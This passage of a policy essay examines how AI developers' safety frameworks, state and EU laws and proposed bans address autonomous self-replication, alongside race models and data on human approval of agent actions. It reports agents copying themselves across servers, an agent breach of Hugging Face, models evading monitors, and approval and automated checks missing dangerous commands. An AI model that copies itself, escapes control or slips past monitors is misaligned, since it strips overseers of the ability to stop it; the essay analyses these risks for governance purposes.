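OpenAI's original rule, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was tougher. It graded models from low to critical in four areas, including autonomy. A model counted as critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, get its own weights out past current security, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that was still critical after the company had added safeguards.

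The 2023 wording on replication set a strict rule with a very high threshold. None of the agents in the replication experiments had to earn enough to cover its own costs or keep running outside a controlled environment, so the rule would not have stopped work on any of the models involved.

OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits the old autonomy category into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, so OpenAI tests for it before release and prepares safeguards. "Long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research categories, which OpenAI only promises to study further. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI says it no longer tracks replication because its accounts of how replication would cause harm are not yet mature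 enough.

OpenAI's new definition of replication is so narrow that it is hard to think of an agent that would fit it. A model has to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also has to do this without using any ability that OpenAI tracks separately, which rules out hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research. An agent that breaks into servers and copies itself onto them would therefore be mainly a cybersecurity matter.

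Air and colleagues conclude that replication "no longer gates releases" at OpenAI. That is true of replication by itself, but the cybersecurity category still imposes requirements. A model that reaches the high level in that category needs safeguards before release and before large-scale use inside the company. At the critical level, OpenAI has to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. If OpenAI found that a model could replicate itself, the only response the framework lists is to make replication a tracked category.

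Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he pointed out that RepliBench had come out the same week and suggested that models were close to autonomous replication. Another critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was milder about this part. It said the research categories seemed good and was more concerned with the risk that models might undermine safeguards unnoticed. OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal defended the new version in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), saying that its purpose is "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it isn't all OpenAI does about safety.

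Mowshowitz has the better case on measurement, since researchers had a detailed benchmark by then, but OpenAI's is stronger on severity. A self-copying agent with little computing power is far from able to kill thousands of people, so a framework for catastrophes can reasonably give it lower priority. OpenAI's position is weakest on the last criterion, harm that cannot be undone. A company should prepare in advance for copies that nobody can fully remove, even if the first ones do little damage.

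### The rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error.

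According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI halts the process. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. (Both articles call this a fifth of the machine, but 20% on top is a sixth of the total.)

This rule is more useful for self-replication than either version of the threshold, because it applies while a model is still in training and nobody has to decide in advance whether the model "can replicate". But it works only if the monitor recognises what the agent is doing, and OpenAI can change the rule as easily as it changed the others.

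### Google DeepMind and the Model Spec

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had perhaps the clearest threshold of the three. It covered a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed this threshold and added two levels of what the company calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. For this level, the framework suggests automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. The September 2025 version has more on models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

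All three companies have therefore shifted from asking whether a model could copy itself to asking whether it could evade the people and programs monitoring it. This makes some sense because a model that copies itself in full view of a working monitor is easy to stop, while one that can deceive its monitor is dangerous even if it stays where it is. But the change leaves less protection against copies held by other people. A monitor inside Google's data centres can't stop a model that has already left them, while the old threshold at least helped the company identify which weights it most needed to keep from leaving.

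OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it concerns propensity rather than capability. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under this version, a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. A 2025 version also prohibited models from pursuing self-preservation, escape from shutdown or the accumulation of computing power as goals in themselves.

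This is about as close as OpenAI comes to telling its models not to replicate without permission, but it leaves room for honest mistakes. If an operator tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens, and traffic doubles overnight, the agent might reasonably conclude that the operator would want it to have a second copy of itself running. The Model Spec also only describes what OpenAI is trying to train into its models, and can't guarantee that the training worked.

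### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on the most advanced AI models. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The plan must also address the risk that models used only within the company might get around its oversight.

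Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Losing control of a model or having its weights taken without permission counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under either rule, a developer would not have to report a model that copied itself to a stranger's server and hurt nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped through a security gap without deceiving its developer might not meet that condition.

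New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026), it requires large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The bill the legislature originally passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's law.

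Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety plan, something only the company would otherwise know, but a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

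California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published plan. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, says it meets baseline legal requirements, while the company's *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go further. California's fines presumably apply only to violations of the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

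The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A first-tier model can complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert, and deceives people only when a tester pushes it to. A second-tier model works at about an expert's level and can reliably evade detection. A third-tier model surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, hides from its monitors, and can gather resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

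The third tier comes close to describing autonomous replication and adaptation, but it also requires superhuman skill. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three servers in Palisade's experiment, falls far short of that. A persistent population of mediocre agents could escape human control even if every agent stayed in the first tier.

### What Europe requires

The EU comes closest to naming self-replication as a problem. The introduction to its AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks to consider. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it. The code's safety chapter treats loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess, and lists self-replication as a possible cause.

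OpenAI's definition of loss of control in the *Frontier Governance Framework* adapts this passage but leaves out self-replication and mentions self-improvement twice, probably because of careless editing.

Europe's reporting rules also cover more than California's. Signatories to the code must make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt, and the code explicitly includes a model exfiltrating its own weights. The other deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

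| Rule | Which models or developers | First report due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations in training; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers, above $500 million revenue | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
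| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, over 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws' training-compute thresholds exclude most of the models that have copied themselves in experiments. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters would therefore need to train on roughly 600 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, more than ten times what developers of open-weight models have reported using. It would need about 60 trillion to reach the European one. The laws target companies with the largest models, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe caused by the strongest systems, but they do little to address a small model running on a stolen server.

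Ordinary criminal law covers some of that gap. Robert Morris was convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for his 1988 worm, and anyone who releases an AI worm onto other people's computers would break the same law. But the offence is breaking into the computers, so it is not a crime for an agent to copy itself onto servers it pays to rent.

### Proposals for an international ban

Some scientists want a ban on self-replication itself. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement proposing several red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems with similar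 or greater abilities.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 public figures signed it, including several Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers' examples include bans on self-replication without human authorisation and on systems that people can't immediately shut down.

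The words "should be able to" make the Beijing statement a limit on capability. If that limit is taken literally, AI systems had crossed it by December 2024, when the Fudan team's Llama and Qwen agents could copy themselves. People had already downloaded those models onto an unknown number of computers. A government can tell developers not to release more such models, but it can't recall the ones already downloaded. Whether a model violated a capability ban would also depend on the harness, because the same weights can fail with one harness and succeed with a better one. If someone published an improved harness, a legal model could become illegal even though its weights hadn't changed.

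### Why is self-replication so hard to define in a rule?

A ban on copying avoids that difficulty but creates another, because ordinary software starts copies of AI systems all the time. When a chatbot gets busy, the cloud service it runs on automatically starts more copies of the model. A programming agent may split a job among five helpers that run on the same model it does. Companies add copies every day with the kind of management software that Zhang and colleagues' agents used to replicate, and they usually want it to work without human involvement.

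The table applies three possible conditions to some realistic cases.

| Case | Is it a copy of the agent? | Did a person approve it? | Can the people responsible stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service adds 50 copies of a chatbot at a busy hour | Yes | Only in advance, through a setting | Yes |
| A programming agent starts five helpers | Yes, with different instructions | Usually only in advance | Yes |
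| Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen on another computer | No, it is another model | Yes, in the experiment | Yes, in the experiment |
| An agent copies its harness and keeps using a company's model | In part | Perhaps not | Yes, if the company cuts off access |
| An agent rents a server with its own earnings and installs its weights there | Yes | No | Perhaps not |

A rule against any copying would forbid the first two cases, which nobody objects to. A rule against copying without human approval is better, but lawyers would have to decide what counts as approval. If a general setting is enough, a careless company could authorise unlimited copying by turning it on, but requiring a person to approve every copy would make cloud services slower and more expensive.

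Defining "itself" is just as hard. A strict definition that requires the same weights and harness would miss an agent that switches to a newer model whenever one comes out. The Beijing statement addresses this by including new systems of similar or greater ability, but that would still miss Opus 4.6 installing Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model that could make further copies. Widening the rule to include any AI system that installs another would catch much of what programming agents legitimately do, since installing software is part of their job.

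The last column of the table is probably the best basis for a rule. A law could require anyone who runs agents able to start copies to keep a list of those copies and be able to shut down every one, and it could forbid unlisted copies. This would allow busy chatbots and programming helpers but forbid the agent on its rented server. It also fits the restraint argument, which is much more about people's ability to stop a system than about copying.

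Even this rule would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors would have to find copies that are missing from the list, and from outside, a rented server running a rogue copy looks much like one running a customer's ordinary chatbot. Cloud companies could help by checking who their customers are and whether a person is responsible for each account, but these checks wouldn't cover copies on home computers.

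## Could competition wear down developers' restraint?

Competition could make AI developers less careful because a cautious firm pays for its caution, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose extra safety tests would delay a new agent by a month and cost its developer $50 million in sales. Skipping the tests adds a 1% chance that the agent escapes and does $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The tests would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, and it makes more money by skipping them.

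A company without rivals would face the same temptation, but if it delayed its agent by a month, most of its customers would wait. If it had a rival, some of them would buy the rival's agent instead and never come back. The restraint argument assumes that developers have decisive reasons never to give up the ability to stop a system. Reasons that would be decisive for a company without rivals may not be enough for one that is losing customers.

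### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition could wear down developers' restraint. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

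A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, so both keep cutting until each team's safety is 0.5.

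At that point, a team that cut its safety level further, to 0.4, would have an expected payoff of 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. Going back up to 0.6 would also give it about 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 it gets by staying where it is. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed safe.

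The general formula comes from the same comparison. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε times its 1/n chance of winning. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three levels of information.

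| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every column. The full model has one exception, which occurs when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

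More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When all teams have full information, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, and at full enmity a lead of 0.1 allows it a safety level of only 0.1 without losing the race. Teams with no information can't tell when skimping on safety would decide the race, so they skimp less.

### Which precautions go first?

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for working out which precautions a race would remove. When µ is raised to 2, skimping on safety gains a team relatively little, and two hostile teams with no information choose complete safety. So competition mostly threatens precautions that slow a company down a lot, and others may well survive.

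Keeping an off-switch costs little, but months of testing and skilled monitoring staff are expensive. A company under competitive pressure would probably keep the switch and cut back on the testing and staff it needs to know when to use the switch.

Race models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume it harms every team equally. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly, but only careless ones bear the risk. A self-copying agent fits neither assumption well. Most of the damage would fall on strangers whose computers it used, and the developer that released it might well stay in business. That developer would then have less reason to be careful than the teams in either model.

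### Growth of the less careful

Armstrong's teams all cut corners, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a process that could lead to the same outcome even if most developers hold back. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three, because companies customise them differently, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

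In Hendrycks's story, one company tells its agents not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents tend to do better because they have more options. Companies that resist giving agents more freedom lose ground, and the others expand or find imitators. Hendrycks lists the ability to copy itself onto other computers among the harmful features that could give an agent an advantage. Such agents can succeed without anyone intending that outcome. He calls them "selfish", meaning only that they behave in ways that spread them at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and applies the word broadly, even to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors.

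The argument holds only if agents with more autonomy earn more even after accounting for their accidents, and if customers, courts and regulators don't cancel that advantage. It also depends on competition continuing, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop the process.

How quickly firms that remove the off-switch would gain market share depends heavily on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with 10% of the market and grow by 30% a year while the others grow by 20%. They would reach half the market in about 27 years. If they grew by 50% a year, it would take about ten. If removing the off-switch brought no advantage, they would not gain on the others.

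Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to be fast, because many generations could pass in minutes. But that speed applies to systems that already copy and modify themselves freely. As long as people choose which agents to buy, the pace of selection depends on contracts and product launches, and the process resembles breeding more than natural selection. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are generally friendlier to people. However, buyers can select only for what they notice, and Hendrycks points out that an agent can also spread by merely appearing useful.

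One of his own examples suggests that competition can favour safer products. To illustrate evolution outside biology, he describes how Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it had a reputation for being vulnerable to security threats. But browser users could read about the security holes and switch easily. A company that has built its business around one developer's agents would find it harder to switch.

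### Changing the payoffs

Liability can reverse the calculation at the start of this section. If a court would make the developer pay for all the damage its agent did, instead of a tenth, skipping the tests would save $50 million but have an expected cost of $100 million. Under shared standards, every developer has to run the same tests, so they all lose the month and none loses customers to a faster rival.

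Developers can also cooperate without waiting for a government, as Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful but each is tempted to leave that to the others. They argue that firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a firm that gets cheated loses little and the cheat gains little.

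A promise not to release self-copying agents looks like one of the easier promises for developers to keep, because a company that broke it would gain hardly anything and might give away its model's weights. A promise to spend three extra months on testing is much harder to keep, because a company that skipped the testing would gain a three-month lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to full racing speed, and sees what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, because its rival doesn't want to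 cause a disaster either. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

However, a risk that counts as "low" here can still be alarming. Suppose both firms' profits grow 30% a year when they race, but 15% a year when they keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better by slowing down only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 15% a year. At 10% a year they would both rather race, although a disaster would then be more likely than not within seven years. Cooperation between firms therefore protects the public only to the extent that the firms themselves would lose from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also counted the harm to society would slow down more readily.

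Their model reverses the 2013 model's finding about information. A firm that can hide its internal progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to cheat. The two results don't conflict, because the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and never see each other react, while these firms watch each other continuously. Real AI companies are more like these firms, which makes openness about unreleased models look helpful on balance.

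Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that players may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is about whether one firm's pause changes what the others do. Holding back makes everyone safer if a rival would stop too, but if the rival will go ahead anyway, the firm that holds back gives up the prize and suffers the same disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the same question for governments and argues that racing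 to build artificial general intelligence faces serious problems even as a matter of national self-interest.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading developers' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would halt development if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that language in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the explanation given for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace for the whole field, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*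 quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was already weaker than many people thought. GovAI traces an escape clause in the policy's footnotes. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Until the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

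Some outsiders had relied on the promise anyway. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post explaining the rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression.

In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a model able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the race models are about. Anthropic also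 says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to do so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in a provision dating from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. The company has to confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If two companies both had this rule, they could keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other only if each believed its own were stronger, which is quite easy to imagine.

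These changes are good evidence that competition weakens promises about safeguards, but they do not show that it has already forced anyone to release something dangerous. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it changed its policy because it expected the pressure. GovAI adds that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have triggered a pause. A weaker policy that a company applies honestly may be better than a strict one that tempts it to fudge its tests.

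Neither policy allows an AI system to copy itself onto outside machines, and neither company has argued that competition requires this. But they have loosened their promises about how much protection to have in place before going ahead. That could still lead to accidental self-replication if a company released a capable agent before it had secured the weights or finished testing. Companies have already dropped one limit on autonomy itself, and now sell the shopping agents they once held back. Competition probably played a part, but the agents also became more reliable, and customers can still switch them off.

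### Attempts to slow the race

Companies also imitate each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. OpenAI recently began monitoring models in training despite the added computing costs, which suggests that it does not always give in to competitive pressure. But it did so after the embarrassment of the Hugging Face breach, and the monitoring protects the company as well as everyone else.

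In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. On 12 September Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei.

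More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but saw other forces still pushing for speed. Some critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

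Public statements like these have some value, even though they are easy to make. In the middle range of risk, where Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing can last, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a credible announcement could lead both to slow down. For the announcement to be credible, each company would need some way to check what the others are training. Rules that bind everyone would probably have to come from governments. Amodei is impatient with their pace, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

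### How traders lost the individual decision

Stock exchanges have already competed on speed, and people were too slow. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange still relied heavily on human specialists. It took 10.1 seconds on average to fill a small order that could be carried out immediately, and it handled 79% of the trading in the shares listed there. By October 2009 it had cut the time to 0.7 seconds, but its share of that trading had fallen to 25%, according to a review that the US Securities and Exchange Commission published in 2010. Speed was only part of the reason, because new trading rules had also helped its electronic rivals, but this is roughly what Hendrycks's argument predicts. Nobody can check individual orders at that speed, so people moved to writing the trading programs and setting limits on them.

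On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated programs sold to one another. An automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract on a Chicago exchange was enough to halt the fall. After the crash of 1987, regulators had introduced circuit breakers that suspend trading when the whole market drops steeply, but the 2010 fall was too small to trigger them. Within weeks regulators added a five-minute pause in trading of any large company's share that moved by 10% within five minutes. The pauses applied to all traders, so obeying them put no firm at a disadvantage.

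Competition led trading firms to stop having humans approve each decision, but the firms still wanted programs they could stop. Knight Capital learned why in August 2012, when its faulty software made millions of unintended trades and lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its engineers had the authority to shut the software down throughout, but they didn't understand what was wrong, and one of their attempted repairs made it worse.

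The comparison supports the view that competition leads people to give up close supervision well before they give up the off-switch. But regulators would find a self-copying agent harder to deal with afterwards than a market crash. Circuit breakers work because trades pass through exchanges that can suspend them, and an agent running on rented or stolen machines would have no central point where it could be stopped. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades, whereas finding and removing an agent's copies from other people's computers could take months.

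## Could full autonomy arrive through many small acts of delegation?

Trading firms stopped approving individual orders but kept the power to shut their programs down. Delegation can weaken even that power, because a company that has used an AI system for years may depend on it too much to switch it off.

An imaginary insurer has 20 people who settle claims. It gives an agent the simplest claims, and when the agent does well, the insurer gives it harder ones. The agent comes to settle claims faster than anybody can read its decisions, so the staff check only a sample. The insurer stops replacing people who leave. Newer employees never learn to settle difficult claims themselves, and the manual for settling them goes out of date. After four years, three people are left, and they mostly look after the agent. Each change made sense at the time, and the board never voted to depend on the agent.

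The off-switch still works, but the insurer now needs much stronger evidence of a fault to justify using it. Suppose someone suspects a fault that would cost $10 million. In the first year, switching the agent off for a week costs $50,000, which is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 0.5%. In the fourth year, a week without the agent costs $4 million in late payments and temporary staff, so the chance must exceed 40%. The insurer will therefore leave the agent running after warnings that would once have led it to switch the agent off.

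This falls short of full autonomy in the strict sense, since a person can still stop the agent. But it weakens the restraint argument almost as much. That argument depends on developers noticing when they are about to give up control, and none of the insurer's decisions looked like giving it up.

### When approval becomes a habit

Some of the best data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

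The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that people keep supervising as they gain experience, but switch from approving every step to watching for trouble.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate is a rough measure of watchfulness. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users set longer tasks, each turn also leaves more time for an interruption, so the rate per minute may not have risen. People who distrusted the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

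Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it reflects growing trust as well as growing ability.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported much less flattering figures about human approval. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most of the requests were surely harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which uses AI to judge each action, blocked 89%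 of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make the product more pleasant to use. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, an agent that attempted ten such actions would get at least one through 69% of the time. Other companies are making the same change. The automated check in Cursor, a rival programming tool, blocks around 4% of the actions it examines,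 and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use it.

On this evidence, replacing the human check was right. Users can reverse the change with a couple of keystrokes, and the agent asks for approval again if the new check blocks it three times in a row. But either way, the decision goes back to a person who, judging by the experiment, would stop about one dangerous command in seven.

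People pay attention to some approval requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. An approval step probably works much better when it is rare and concerns something the user cares about.

### Who reads the code?

AI companies have delegated more of their own work than most of their customers have. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from low single-digit percentages before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in useful work.

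Someone has to check all this code. An engineer who spent a fifth of the week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 160% of a week to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and a separate Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the extra check is valuable, but most of the bugs would still have got through.

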